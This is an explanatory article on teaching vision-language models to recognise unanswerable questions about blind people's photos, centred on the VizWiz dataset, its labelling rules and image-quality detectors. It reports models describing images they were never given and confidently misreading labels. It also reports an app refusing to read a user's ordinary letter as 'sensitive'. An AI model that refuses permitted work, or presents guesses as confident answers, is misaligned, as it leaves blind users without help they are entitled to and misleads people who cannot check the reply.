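# Teaching Vision Models to Recognize Unanswerable Questions About Blurry or Misframed Photos

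## Photo questions from blind people and why some cannot be answered

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. Blind people use phone apps for this, for example to read a label or tell two cans apart. One user took a photo and asked, "What type of pills are these?" Sighted crowd workers who later looked at the photo agreed that it was an "unsuitable image".

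The pills question comes from the VizWiz dataset, which Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) published in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*. The dataset contains more than 31,000 questions that blind people asked about their own photos. Crowd workers judged that 28.63% of those questions could not be answered from the photo. A sighted person who takes a blurry photo of a pill bottle sees the blur and tries again, but a blind person finds out only if the reply mentions it. If the reply is a guess, the person may have no way to tell it from a real answer.

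### From remote helpers to AI

The dataset is named after the VizWiz app. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) describes an early iPhone version. The user took a photo and spoke a question, and the app sent both to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Eleven blind people used the app in their daily lives and asked 82 questions, of which 55 could be answered from the photos. Seventeen photos were too blurry and nine were too dark.

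The human helpers often said so when they could not see enough to answer. One replied "I can't tell" to a question about the colour of a pillow. Bigham and colleagues counted accurate replies like "This image is too blurry" as correct, and by that standard the first reply was right in 71 of 82 cases. But when a user asked what temperature an oven was set to, one worker answered 425 degrees and warned that the image was difficult to see, while two others answered 400 and 450 with no warning. The first reply took 133 seconds on average.

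The app was released to the public in May 2011 and collected 72,205 questions over four years. Be My Eyes launched in 2015 and connected blind people to sighted volunteers over live video. Microsoft's Seeing AI launched in 2017 and provided automatic descriptions. In 2023, Be My Eyes added Be My AI, which sends the photo to an AI model and lets the user ask it questions.

Some blind people now use these tools regularly. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who already used AI to describe photos. To identify products, 77% used Be My AI, 70% used Seeing AI and 38% used ChatGPT. More than 45% said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label, although several of the tools carry warnings against it. Privacy is part of the appeal, since asking another person for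 help reveals which medicines someone takes. So a question like the one about the pills may well go to a model today, with no person to point out that the photo is blurry.

### How a model gets from a photo to an answer

The model behind such an app is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), which documents one of them, sets out the usual design. A neural network called a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. A second, smaller component, the connector, converts these into "vision tokens", which have the same format as the units of text that a language model works with. The vision tokens and the words of the question then go into the language model as one sequence, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. In symbols, with $v$ for the vision tokens, $x$ for the question and $y_1,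 \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid v, x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each factor is a probability distribution over possible next tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these models, explains that the model samples a token from that distribution or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and repeats.

This procedure does not check whether $v$ contains the evidence. A black photo produces vision tokens just as a sharp one does, and the formula still assigns probabilities to the next word. The model will answer "I can't tell from this photo" only if its training has made those words likely. The question alone also makes some answers more likely than others. Someone who asks what drink is in a can probably has a soft drink or a beer, so a language model can give one of those answers without using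 the image.

Training seems to make models more prone to answering unanswerable questions. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, suggest that the usual training stages overwhelmingly reward responses with content, so the model tends to answer regardless of what the image shows. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, suspect that training on human ratings has the same effect, because raters tend to dislike "I am unsure" and to like a plausible answer. Both explanations were offered after the fact, but the behaviour itself is well documented.

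*MIRAGE* (2026) reports an extreme test in which the images were removed from a set of visual questions. Most of the models tested still answered with high confidence 90 to 100% of the time, describing pictures they had not been given. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 14 VLMs answered without relevant visual evidence at rates from 57.3% to 75.0%. An app can easily detect a missing image, but a useless photo is harder to detect.

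He and Chen come closer to that situation. They had one AI model write questions about ordinary photographs (not blind people's) and used others to filter and check them. Half of the questions in the final set could not be answered from the photograph. They then gave the questions to eleven VLMs without hinting that the models could decline. The eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and the three closed ones 16.3%. When asked only whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, the open models flagged 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed ones 94.9%. The models can often recognize an unanswerable question when asked to look for one, so much of their failure to decline is not due to perception.

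### Four situations that look the same to the user

A question is unanswerable if a sighted person could not answer it from the photo supplied. Questions can be unanswerable for different reasons, which call for different advice.

The photo may be too poor to read, as with the pills. In the worst case, sighted people cannot tell what it shows, and no question about it can be answered. Such a photo is called an unrecognizable image. When the damage is milder, whether a question can be answered depends on what it asks. For example, blur that hides the dosage on a bottle may leave the colour of the cap clear.

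Misframing is a different problem: the photo cuts off or misses the thing asked about, however sharp the rest of it is. One early VizWiz user asked, "What kind of drink does this can hold?" and a worker replied that there was "no can in the picture". (Two other workers answered that it was an energy drink. Either enough of the can was in view to go on, or they guessed.)

A clear, well-aimed photo can also lack the answer. When Garg and colleagues assembled product photos for a test of VLMs, they threw out those that showed only a barcode, because a person looking at the photo could not verify what the product was. Turning the package around would solve that problem, but some questions would remain unanswerable whatever the photo showed. In an example from Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, a photo shows that a cat is awake, so "Is the cat asleep or awake?" is answerable, but "What emotion is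 this cat feeling right now?" is not. *VB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark on what photos reveal, cites Davis's earlier observation that even perfect vision does not help if the relevant fact is hidden behind something or is not visual.

Finally, the photo may be good enough for a person but not for the model. Garg and colleagues kept only photos of products that they could identify themselves, including 1,130 photos with blur, bad framing, rotation or similar faults. One shows a blurred can of Great Value light red kidney beans. GPT-4.1 identified it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified it as a can of Dole sliced strawberries in syrup and described a Dole logo, lettering beneath it and a picture of strawberries on the label. Llama 3.2 90B answered tomato soup, and Molmo 72B answered turkey chili. All four models misidentified a 12-pack of Sprite Zero in a misframed photo. GPT-4.1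 answered Dr Pepper, and the other three answered Pepsi. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the four overall, but it failed to identify the product correctly and in full in about a quarter of the low-quality photos.

The bean question is answerable, since sighted people could read the can. Models differ in how well they handle readable photos, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on this one while GPT-4.1 did not. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one may read both labels without trouble. The dataset's answerability label for the question would not change, because poor photos, misframing and missing facts are properties of the photo and the question together, whichever model is used.

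The person holding the can, though, cannot see any of this. "Strawberries in syrup" is as wrong as a made-up name for the pills, and a model likely to give that answer should decline. Learning to predict the answerability label is therefore only part of the task, because a model could predict that label perfectly and still answer questions about every readable photo that it misreads.

### Declining, and declining too often

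An abstention is a response to the question that declines to answer it instead of guessing. In a study of a VLM app, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted "Sorry, I cannot determine the color of the wave from this image" as an abstention, but put timeouts and replies that ignored the question in separate categories.

A retake request is an abstention that asks for another photo and ideally says what to change. Sometimes a small change is enough. Garg and colleagues describe a photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, that was blurred, rotated 90 degrees and framed so that half of the "M" was missing. All four models failed on it. In a second photo, the camera had moved just enough to include the whole "M", and three of the four models got it right even though the box was still blurred and sideways. But when a user asks what a cat is feeling, a retake request only wastes their time, and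 it would be more useful to say plainly that a photo cannot show this.

Over-abstention means declining questions that can be answered from the photo. A model that declines the bean question therefore over-abstains, even if it would otherwise have wrongly answered "strawberries". A test that compares abstentions only with the answerability label will penalise the model for declining, while a test that checks whether its answer would have been right will not. For the user, a correct answer is best, abstention is second best, and a confident mistake is worst.

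Both errors occur in everyday use. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app modelled on Seeing AI and running on GPT-4o, and collected two weeks of entries from each in late 2024. The participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged 549 of them answerable from the photo. The app gave false information in response to 122 of those 549 (22.2%) and abstained on another 59 (10.8%). It did worst at reading text, where it gave false information in 34.6% of replies and abstained in another 17.9%. The mistakes were often small, such as reading 200 mg on a medicine as 100 mg.

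The app's abstentions did little to prevent such mistakes. It declined to read text fairly often, but mostly because the model had classed the content as sensitive. It refused to read one participant's letter but read another's aloud, including salary details. When text was unreadable, it gave a confident-sounding answer instead of abstaining. Users therefore faced both misplaced refusals and unreliable answers, and the abstention rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

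The harm from a wrong answer depends on the question. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents had canned pears identified as peaches, in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches. Another got medicine names that were completely different from those on the packet. A needless refusal does less harm each time, but the user then has to take another photo, which two-thirds of respondents called the hardest part of the process, or find a sighted person and perhaps give up some privacy. If this happens often enough, the app is no longer worth using.

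Reducing one error tends to increase the other. When He and Chen asked their closed models to judge answerability directly, the models caught nearly all of the unanswerable questions, but the share of answerable questions they accepted fell from 98.0% to 68.4%. An app that followed those judgments would turn away almost a third of answerable questions. That might be acceptable for a question about pills, but almost certainly not for one about the colour of a pillow.

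## Deciding which questions count as unanswerable

Scoring a model on its refusals requires first deciding which questions cannot be answered. He and Chen had questions written for this purpose and checked them. For photos taken by blind people, the usual source is the VizWiz dataset, now generally called VizWiz-VQA, in which every question has an answerability label. The label comes from ten crowd workers who saw only the photo and the typed question. A model trained on these labels learns to decline where those workers would have declined, so its builder needs to know what instructions the workers had and how their answers were combined into one label.

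### Which questions made it into the dataset

The VizWiz app collected 72,205 questions from 11,045 people. Users who had agreed to share their questions anonymously asked 48,169 of them, and Gurari and colleagues removed about 31% of those before publishing the rest. They also had crowd workers transcribe the recordings, so that no voices remain, and re-saved the photos to remove hidden data such as the location.

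Half of the removals had nothing to do with privacy: 7,477 recordings contained fewer than two words of question. The rest came out in a privacy review, in which crowd workers first flagged 4,626 photos that showed a face, a full name, an address, an account number or something else that could identify the user. Two members of the research team went through what was left and took out another 2,693. These included 725 cluttered scenes and 578 low-quality images in which they suspected private information without being able to find it. Their worry about the low-quality images was that someone might enhance a blurred or overexposed photo until the private details became readable. (The removals add up to 14,796, which should leave 33,373 questions. The dataset has 31,173, and Gurari and colleagues do not account for the other 2,200.)

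Which blurry photos were removed depended partly on who reviewed them. In *Supplementary Materials*, Gurari, Li and colleagues describe a trial in which three experts reviewed the same 1,000 questions. The experts flagged 64 for removal, but 44 of those were flagged by only one expert. They disagreed mostly over questions they were unsure about, such as those with poor photos.

Excluding low-quality photos had little effect on the dataset's share of unanswerable questions. If the team had kept all 578 of these images and none of the questions had been answerable, the share would have risen from 28.63% to 29.9%. Excluding the photos that crowd workers flagged may have raised the share by a larger amount. A worker can flag a name or an account number only if it is legible, so this group probably included many sharp, well-aimed photos. If all 4,626 of their questions had been answerable, keeping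 them would have lowered the share to about 25%.

The loss of subject matter worries me less as a matter of percentages than of coverage.

The privacy rules covered prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail, and a wrong answer about any of them can cause harm. A model can do well on VizWiz-VQA after training on very few such documents.

Gurari and colleagues divided the 2018 release into 20,000 questions for training, 3,173 for validation (checking a model during development) and 8,000 for the final test. The files in use now are different. lmms-lab's *Dataset Card for "VizWiz-VQA"*, describing a copy formatted for testing models, lists 4,319 validation and 8,000 test questions. The 28.63% figure is for the 2018 release, so anyone working with newer files would need to recount.

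### What the crowd workers could answer

Gurari and colleagues hired new workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected ten answers to every question, instead of using the replies the app's users had received when they asked. The workers had to be in the United States and to have completed more than 500 jobs with at least 95% approved.

Workers were to answer in a brief phrase. For questions they could not answer, they had two set responses, both of which count as declining. "Unsuitable image" was for photos too poor to answer from, such as those that were all white, all black or too blurry. "Unanswerable" was for questions that could not be answered from the image for any other reason.

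Other instructions encouraged workers to answer. If they did not know something, such as the breed of a dog, they were told to "provide your best guess". If a question called for speculation, they were to give an answer that most people would agree on. Guessing makes sense when the dog is in plain view and the worker just doesn't know the breed. When a label is only half legible, a guess and "unsuitable image" are both defensible. After each question, workers also marked whether they thought they had answered correctly (yes, maybe or no), but the labelling rule does not use those replies.

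### Turning ten answers into one label

Gurari and colleagues call a question unanswerable if at least half of its ten answers are "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image". Under that rule, 28.63% of questions are unanswerable, but they put 34.6% in the "unanswerable" category when they break the dataset down by answer type. They don't explain the difference of about 1,860 questions in the paper or its supplement.

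The most likely explanation is that the second count is based on each question's most popular answer. "Unanswerable" can be the most popular answer with far fewer than five votes if the other workers all word their answers differently. For about a quarter of the questions, the most popular answer had only two or three votes, so this could happen often.

The table shows how much the rule matters by applying three rules to five validation questions. The questions come from *VizWiz VQA*, a copy of the validation questions on the website Hugging Face that lists all ten answers to each. Only the exact word "unanswerable" counts as declining to answer.

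| Question | The ten answers | At least half decline | More than half decline | Most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the expiration date on this bus pass? | 3 "unanswerable", 1 "blurry", 6 giving 8 July 2011 in four spellings | answerable | answerable | unanswerable |
| Can you tell me what these are please? | 3 "unanswerable", 1 "no i cant", 2 "pills", 2 "tablets", 2 longer answers | answerable | answerable | unanswerable |
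| Alright see if you can see the ORCA serial number now. | 5 "unanswerable", 4 "no", 1 "no serial number" | unanswerable | answerable | unanswerable |
| What is this? | 5 "unanswerable", 2 "finger", 1 each of "thumb", "person" and "instructions" | unanswerable | answerable | unanswerable |
| What type of pills are these? | 7 "unanswerable", 1 each of "medication", "capsule" and "vitamins" | unanswerable | unanswerable | unanswerable |

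Six of the ten workers read the same date on the bus pass, but they wrote it differently and no version got more than two votes, so "unanswerable" wins with three. A model trained on that label would learn to refuse a question that most people could answer. The question about the serial number has the opposite problem. All ten workers failed to find one, but "no" counts as an answer, so the question only just reaches the threshold of five "unanswerable" votes.

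The second question in the table is also about medicine. Four workers answered "pills" or "tablets", which the user may well have known from touch, and one read the label as "citalopram 20mg tablets", an antidepressant. If that worker was right, the photo contained a useful answer, but the other nine workers missed it or left it out.

These cases are not rare among the first 75 validation questions. Of those questions, 42 are unanswerable if at least half of the workers must decline to answer, and 35 if more than half must. "Unanswerable" is the most popular answer to 49 and ties for first place on another five. These 75 questions are much harder than the dataset as a whole, so the counts don't measure the true size of the gap between 28.63% and 34.6%. But they fit the explanation that the larger figure counts questions whose most popular answer is "unanswerable".

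### Why ten people give different answers

*Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) lists nine possible reasons for such disagreement. The study covers the 29,921 VizWiz questions whose ten answers were not all identical and, for comparison, 15,034 questions from VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions that sighted people wrote about ordinary photos. Five crowd workers looked at each question with its answers and ticked every reason that applied. A reason counted if at least two workers ticked it.

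The most common reason answers differed was ambiguity (81.3%), as when someone asks "What is this?" about a photo with several objects in it. Differences in the level of detail came next (72.9%), followed by synonyms (68.3%). The percentages overlap because workers usually ticked several reasons for the same question. Careless work was rarely a reason, with spam accounting for about 1.1% of the questions across the two datasets.

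When workers use synonyms or give different amounts of detail, their votes split, but the split isn't evidence that the photo lacks the answer. This happened with the bus pass, and software that treats different spellings of a date as one answer would fix that case. Ambiguity is harder to handle because two workers may have answered different questions.

Low image quality was a reason for disagreement in 23.8% of the VizWiz questions, which came from blind users, against 2.6% of those from VQA 2.0. So poor photos often leave workers divided, with some declining to answer and others offering an answer. Some of those answers will be good readings of a difficult photo and others will be the guesses that the instructions asked for, but the votes alone are not enough to tell them apart.

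### Experts often disagree with the label

A more careful viewer might settle some of these cases. For *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), Huh, Xu and colleagues hired 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people to give detailed answers to 600 VizWiz questions. These experts spent nearly four minutes on each question, compared with an average of 36 seconds for the original crowd workers. The resulting dataset, VizWiz-LF, also contains answers from six models.

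| | Expert answered | Expert declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answerable | 309 | 61 | 370 |
| Labelled unanswerable | 99 | 131 | 230 |

The experts answered 43% of the questions labeled "unanswerable". Huh and colleagues put the agreement between experts and crowd at 52% in their text, but their counts (440 of 600) and their results table both give 73%, so that is the figure to use.

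Even 73% agreement is weaker than it looks, because someone who called every question answerable without looking at the photos would agree with the label 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.42 here, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Some of the 99 answers are plainly better than the label. For one photo, several crowd workers declined to identify an object, and others called it lotion or a bottle. The expert described a pink bottle from Avon, the cosmetics company, with some of its text in French. That does not fully identify the product, but it might be enough to tell two bottles apart. According to Huh and colleagues, this kind of disagreement often arose when the majority of crowd workers outvoted a few who had given an answer.

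The 61 refusals on "answerable" questions have more mixed causes. Huh and colleagues attribute them to experts not recognizing a particular object, and ten people together are likely to recognize more than one person does. But the crowd workers did not always know the answer. When asked for the brand of some shoes, some answered Keds and others Vans, while the expert replied that the photo was blurry and the brand label was not visible. The dataset labels this question answerable, although at least some of the people who answered it must have been wrong.

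There are reasons not to treat the experts as the truth either. Only one expert saw each question. Huh and colleagues also used GPT-4 to sort the replies, and counted a reply as declining if any sentence in it admitted to being unable to answer, even if another sentence offered a tentative guess. Such mixed replies were common. Of the expert replies to questions labelled unanswerable, 62% contained an answer and 56% contained a refusal, so at least 18% contained both. (Another figure in the paper does not fit: it has refusals in only 6% of expert replies to answerable questions, which would be about 22 and not 61. The accuracy scores for the experts match the 61.)

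Huh and colleagues took equal numbers of questions from four categories, such as reading text and identifying objects, so the 600 questions are not a random sample and the 43% may not hold for VizWiz-VQA as a whole. It is still high enough that when a model disagrees with the label on a particular question, the model may well be right.

### One label or the share who declined

A builder who has all ten answers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the votes. If $d$ of the ten workers declined, the share is $s = d/10$. The usual hard label throws away everything except which side of the line $s$ falls on:

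$$z = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (unanswerable)} & \text{if } s \ge 0.5 \\ 0 \text{ (answerable)} & \text{if } s < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

With hard labels, a question that five workers declined looks the same in training as one that all ten declined, and the opposite of one that four declined. Yet the difference between four and five is often luck. Suppose that 40% of all possible workers would decline a certain question. If ten of them answer independently, the chance that five or more decline is

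$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{10-k} \approx 0.37$$

So that question would get the label "unanswerable" more than a third of the time, even though most people would answer it.

The alternative is to train the model to predict the share. Let $p$ be the model's estimate of the probability that a worker would decline. A standard training loss is

$$L = -\,s \log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

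which is smallest when $p = s$. For the bus pass the target is 0.3, and for the last pills question in the table it is 0.7. Bhattacharya and colleagues used the same idea for ordinary answers: if seven people say "pillows", two say "blanket" and one says "sheets", the targets are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They did not test it on refusals, so the case for it here rests on the arithmetic and not on a direct comparison.

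Predicting the share of workers who would decline a question also lets the builder choose the cut-off later. An app could decline a question about medicine when the predicted share is three in ten, but decline one about the colour of a pillow only when it reaches eight in ten. A model trained on hard labels also produces a probability, but its training pushes that probability towards 0 or 1 even on questions where workers were split.

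The share of workers who declined is a noisy measurement. With ten workers and a true rate of 50%, its standard error is about 16 percentage points. It is also affected by the instruction to guess, and it doesn't measure the chance that an answer would be wrong. Four workers who confidently give a wrong answer lower the share as much as four who give the right one. A builder will also need the hard label to compare results with published ones. A reasonable compromise is to train on the share, report scores on the hard label, and have people with more time review test questions where between three and seven workers declined.

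Keeping two shares, one for each special answer, would be better still, because a photo that eight workers marked unsuitable calls for a retake request, while a sharp photo that lacks the answer may not. The Hugging Face copy does not seem to allow this, because whoever prepared the files appears to have merged the two answers. None of its first 75 questions has "unsuitable image" among its answers, not even the one about the type of pills, for which Gurari and colleagues give "unsuitable image" as the agreed answer.

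## Finding out what is wrong with the photo

When an app finds a question unanswerable, it still needs to tell the user something useful. A blurred photo and a sharp photo of the wrong side of a box call for different advice, but both get the same answerability label. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) added labels that describe the photos. Their dataset, VizWiz-QualityIssues, covers 39,181 images that blind people took with the VizWiz app. About 83% of the images came with a question, and users sent in the rest just to get a description.

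### What sighted people saw

Five crowd workers looked at each image. Each worker either described it in one sentence or clicked a button to report that it was too poor to recognize. The worker then ticked any flaws: blur, too much light, too little light, an obstruction such as a finger over the lens, bad framing, or rotation. Workers could also tick "other" or indicate that the image had no flaws. Chiu and colleagues accepted a label if at least two of the five workers chose it.

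By that rule, 55.6% of the images are badly framed, 41.0% are blurry, 17.5% are rotated and 14.8% are unrecognizable. The other three flaws each appear in 3.6% to 5.6% of the images. A few photos are both too dark and too bright because the phone's flash comes on automatically in a dark room and leaves a bright spot in the middle of the picture. A blind user may not know that the flash went off.

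Chiu and colleagues also write that roughly half of the images (51.6%) have flaws, but 55.6% are labeled "bad framing". The 51.6% is the share of images without the "no flaws" label. An image can be labeled both "no flaws" and "bad framing", because each label needs only two workers' votes. The "no flaws" label applies to 48.4% of images, and the two labels' shares add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the images (over 1,500) have both. The share with some flaw is therefore at least 55.6%.

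Two votes are also a low bar for calling an image unrecognizable. Suppose that one in five of all possible workers would say so about a certain photo. The chance that at least two of five will is

$$1 - 0.8^5 - 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.26$$

So about a quarter of such photos would get the label, even though most people could tell what the photos show. For a question to be labeled "unanswerable", half of the workers must judge it so.

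### Why photo quality does not settle the matter

Chiu and colleagues compared their labels with the answerability labels in VizWiz-VQA. Overall, 28.7% of the questions are unanswerable, and for questions about unrecognizable images the share rises to 58.7%. But only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions have an unrecognizable image. Converted into counts per 1,000 questions, their percentages look like this:

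| | Unanswerable | Answerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognizable image | 87 | 61 | 148 |
| Recognizable image | 200 | 652 | 852 |
| Total | 287 | 713 | 1,000 |

An app that checked only for unrecognizable images, and did so perfectly, would miss 200 of the 287 unanswerable questions. It would also turn away 61 people whose questions had an answer.

The two-vote rule probably explains many of those 61, which are surprising because nobody should be able to answer a question about a photo that shows nothing recognizable. Up to three of the five workers may have recognized the image. A worker can also name a colour without knowing what the photo shows, though they would need to know that to describe it. And the workers who answered the questions had instructions to guess when unsure.

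Someone looking at a blurred photo of a milk carton could probably answer "What color is this?" but almost certainly not "When does it expire?" VizWiz users asked nearly the same two questions about two different photos, and crowd workers answered "green" to the first and declined to answer the second. A score based on the photo alone can't be right for both questions about the carton.

The workers' own replies support this. Gurari and colleagues found that for 28% of images, at least two of the ten workers who answered the question called the image unsuitable. That is almost double the 14.8% that Chiu and colleagues count as unrecognizable. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because two votes out of ten are easier to reach than two out of five. Still, part of the gap must be photos that are good enough to describe but too poor to answer the question.

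Legible photos of medication packages often lack the information needed to answer the user's question. In *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments*, Davis, Xie and Gurari (2020) examined 265 VizWiz photos of such packages. They judged 46% of the photos legible, but only 5% contained enough information to answer the question definitively, so at least 41% were legible but insufficient. Often the key information was only partly in view, or it was unclear what the user wanted to know. "Definitively" is a strict standard, and about half of the photos came without a question, which makes it harder to say what would have been enough. Even so, a blur detector that accepted every legible photo in this set would have accepted far more insufficient photos than sufficient ones.

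### Detecting a poor photo

Software for scoring image quality existed long before VizWiz-QualityIssues, and Chiu and colleagues tried five such programs on their images. Two, BRISQUE and NIQE, rely on hand-designed measurements of the image, and the other three are neural networks. For all five, the scores of recognizable and unrecognizable images overlapped heavily, so a score was a poor guide to whether an image was recognizable.

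One likely reason is that researchers usually built the image-quality datasets behind such programs by taking good photos and damaging them artificially. One of these datasets, LIVE, has 779 images made from 29 originals. Artificial blur does not look much like the blur from a moving hand or a lens that focused on the table behind the bottle. Content can also be recognizable despite a low score, as with the milk carton.

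Chiu and colleagues then trained a detector on their own labels. They took ResNet-152, a network already trained to classify ordinary photos, kept it fixed and trained two small layers on top of it. The detector found 75.1% of the unrecognizable images (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 71.2. Together, these figures imply that about 68% of the images it flagged were actually unrecognizable (its precision). In a set of 1,000 photos with 148 unrecognizable ones, the detector would catch 111, miss 37 and wrongly flag about 53.

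A much cruder method did better on false alarms. It used SIFT, an older technique that looks for distinctive points such as corners. A black or badly blurred photo has few of these. The method found only 42.3% of the unrecognizable images, but 87.2% of the images it flagged were in fact unrecognizable. That might suit an app that interrupts the user only when a photo is clearly unrecognizable.

To detect individual flaws, Chiu and colleagues trained a similar classifier on another network, Xception. The table compares its F1 scores with those of a rule that flags every photo. I calculated the last column, and the approximate figures for framing and blur in the third, from the published rates of each flaw.

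| Flaw | Share of photos | Share of these that are unrecognizable | Classifier's F1 | F1 from flagging every photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | about 19% | 79.6 | 71.5 |
| Blur | 41.0% | about 26% | 80.1 | 58.2 |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8.3% | 71.2 | 29.8 |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% | 57.9 | 10.6 |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% | 55.6 | 10.1 |
| Obstruction | 3.6% | just over 40% | 45.6 | 6.9 |

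The score for framing is only eight points above the score for flagging everything, even though it looks like one of the best. Framing may be hard to judge from an image alone. The workers had to decide whether parts of "necessary items" were missing without seeing a question that would have told them which items were necessary. A photo that cuts off the top of a cereal box is badly framed if the user wants the brand name, but fine if the user wants the weight printed at the bottom. So this label differs from misframing, which depends on what the user asked about.

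For obstructions, by contrast, the classifier's F1 is low, but flagging every photo as obstructed would score far lower. The classifier misses about 60% of obstructions, probably because it had few training examples. These misses matter because a finger over the lens is easy to fix and over 40% of obstructed photos are unrecognizable.

### Adding the question

To predict whether a question can be answered, a model needs both the question and the photo. When Gurari and colleagues released VizWiz in 2018, only one method for a similar task was publicly available. It captioned the photo and measured how closely the caption matched the question. Its developers had trained it to detect questions unrelated to the photo, such as one about a dog when the photo shows a bus.

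This method had an average precision of 30.6 on VizWiz. Average precision measures how well a model ranks unanswerable questions above answerable ones, and a random order would score about 29. A model that Gurari and colleagues trained on VizWiz scored 64 using the image alone and 71.7 using the image and question together.

The prediction therefore depends mostly on the image. This need not contradict the counts above, because a network that sees the whole image can pick up more than its quality. It might learn, for instance, that photos of packages often come with questions about small print, and that these questions often can't be answered.

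### Predicting why a question fails

Chiu and colleagues trained a model to predict both whether a question is unanswerable and why. The model encodes the question, uses the encoding to weight the most relevant parts of the image more heavily, and combines the question with the weighted image. They tried two versions. The first chooses between three options: the question is answerable, the image is unrecognizable, or the image lacks the content needed. The second has two outputs, one for whether the question is unanswerable and one for whether the image is unrecognizable.

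A model with two outputs did slightly better than an otherwise identical model with three options. Average precision for answerability was 73.6 with two outputs and 72.6 with three options. For spotting unrecognizable images among the unanswerable questions, it was 86.6 and 82.2. Chiu and colleagues suggest this is because the three-option version has to label a question "answerable" even when its image is unrecognizable, which cuts the share of "unrecognizable" examples from 14.8% to 8.7%. Their best model, which also used features of individual objects in the image, scored 74.0 and 87.7 on the two tasks.

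Chiu and colleagues measured the 87.7 only on questions that really were unanswerable. An app does not know which questions those are, so the figure overstates how well it would do, because it leaves out the app's errors in judging whether a question can be answered.

The second reason, "the content is missing", is also broader than its name, because it covers every unanswerable question whose image is recognizable. If the photo clearly shows a milk carton but the date is too blurred to read, the correct answer under this scheme is "missing content", and an app might tell the user to point the camera elsewhere when the problem is focus. A question about how a cat feels goes into the same group. To give better advice, a builder would need labels for what stopped people from answering each question, which the image labels and answerability labels do not provide even when combined.

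### Answerability scores since then

The highest documented score on the VizWiz answerability task still appears to be from 2022. In *Less Is More*, Deuser, Habel and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions so that matching images and texts get similar representations. They left CLIP unchanged, joined its output for the photo to its output for the question, and trained a small classifier on the result. One such model had an average precision of 82.86 on the challenge's main test set, and a combination of two reached 83.78, whereas the winners of the previous year's challenge had combined 96 models.

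Deuser and colleagues also trained their classifier to predict the type of answer, with "unsuitable" and "unanswerable" as separate types. So the two answers must have been separate in the files they used, unlike in the copy on Hugging Face. A builder who wants to predict reasons should look for those files.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) report a score of 76.96 in *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering*. The paper is dated September 2026, but it compares the model only with a 2020 challenge entry and an adapted version of a model the team published in 2020, so it is better read as work from that period. The challenge entry is a poor baseline because its average precision of 26.84 and F1 of 42.32 are exactly what a model would get by calling every question unanswerable when 26.84% of them are. Le and colleagues also recount the newer files and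 find that 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions are unanswerable.

Gurari and colleagues held the VizWiz Grand Challenge workshop again in June 2026, but much recent research on answerability uses general VLMs instead of dedicated classifiers. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at the scores a VLM gives to all possible first words of its reply. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these scores whether a VizWiz question was answerable. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, was around 0.9 for several models. The models' own judgments usually did much worse.

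The F1 scores of about 88 in that study are not directly comparable with the 67 or 68 in the older papers, because Zhao and colleagues count "answerable" as the class to find. A program that called every question answerable would score 81 on the same data.

Zhao and colleagues also found that CLIP alone gave a strong signal, which they took as a sign of bias in the datasets. A classifier may do well on VizWiz by learning what unusable photos and difficult questions usually look like, without checking whether the photo answers the question.

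Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tested models on questions where that shortcut is less useful. Their 10,000 examples come from UNK-VQA, a dataset made by changing the words of ordinary questions or altering the photos. For every kind of change, half of the examples they chose were still answerable. The signals they tried from InstructBLIP (an older VLM), CLIP and other tools gave AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. Zhao and colleagues got an AUC of about 0.89 from InstructBLIP on VizWiz. The two teams used different probes, so the datasets may not explain all of this very large difference.

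In one experiment, Kim and colleagues covered the part of the photo that the question was about. The model's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.03 when they covered a random area of the same size, so the model was using the relevant part of the photo. But the size of the drop predicted whether the question was answerable no better than chance (AUC 0.50), which means a model can use the relevant part of the photo and still give an answer that it doesn't support.

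A classifier that scores high on VizWiz is still useful in an app. Blind users do send unusable photos, and the classifier will catch many of them because it has learned what they look like. It is more likely to fail on a sharp photo of the wrong side of a medicine box. Newer systems also have trouble with such cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found none that exceeded 65% accuracy on both answerable and unanswerable questions, though its test did not use blind people's photos.

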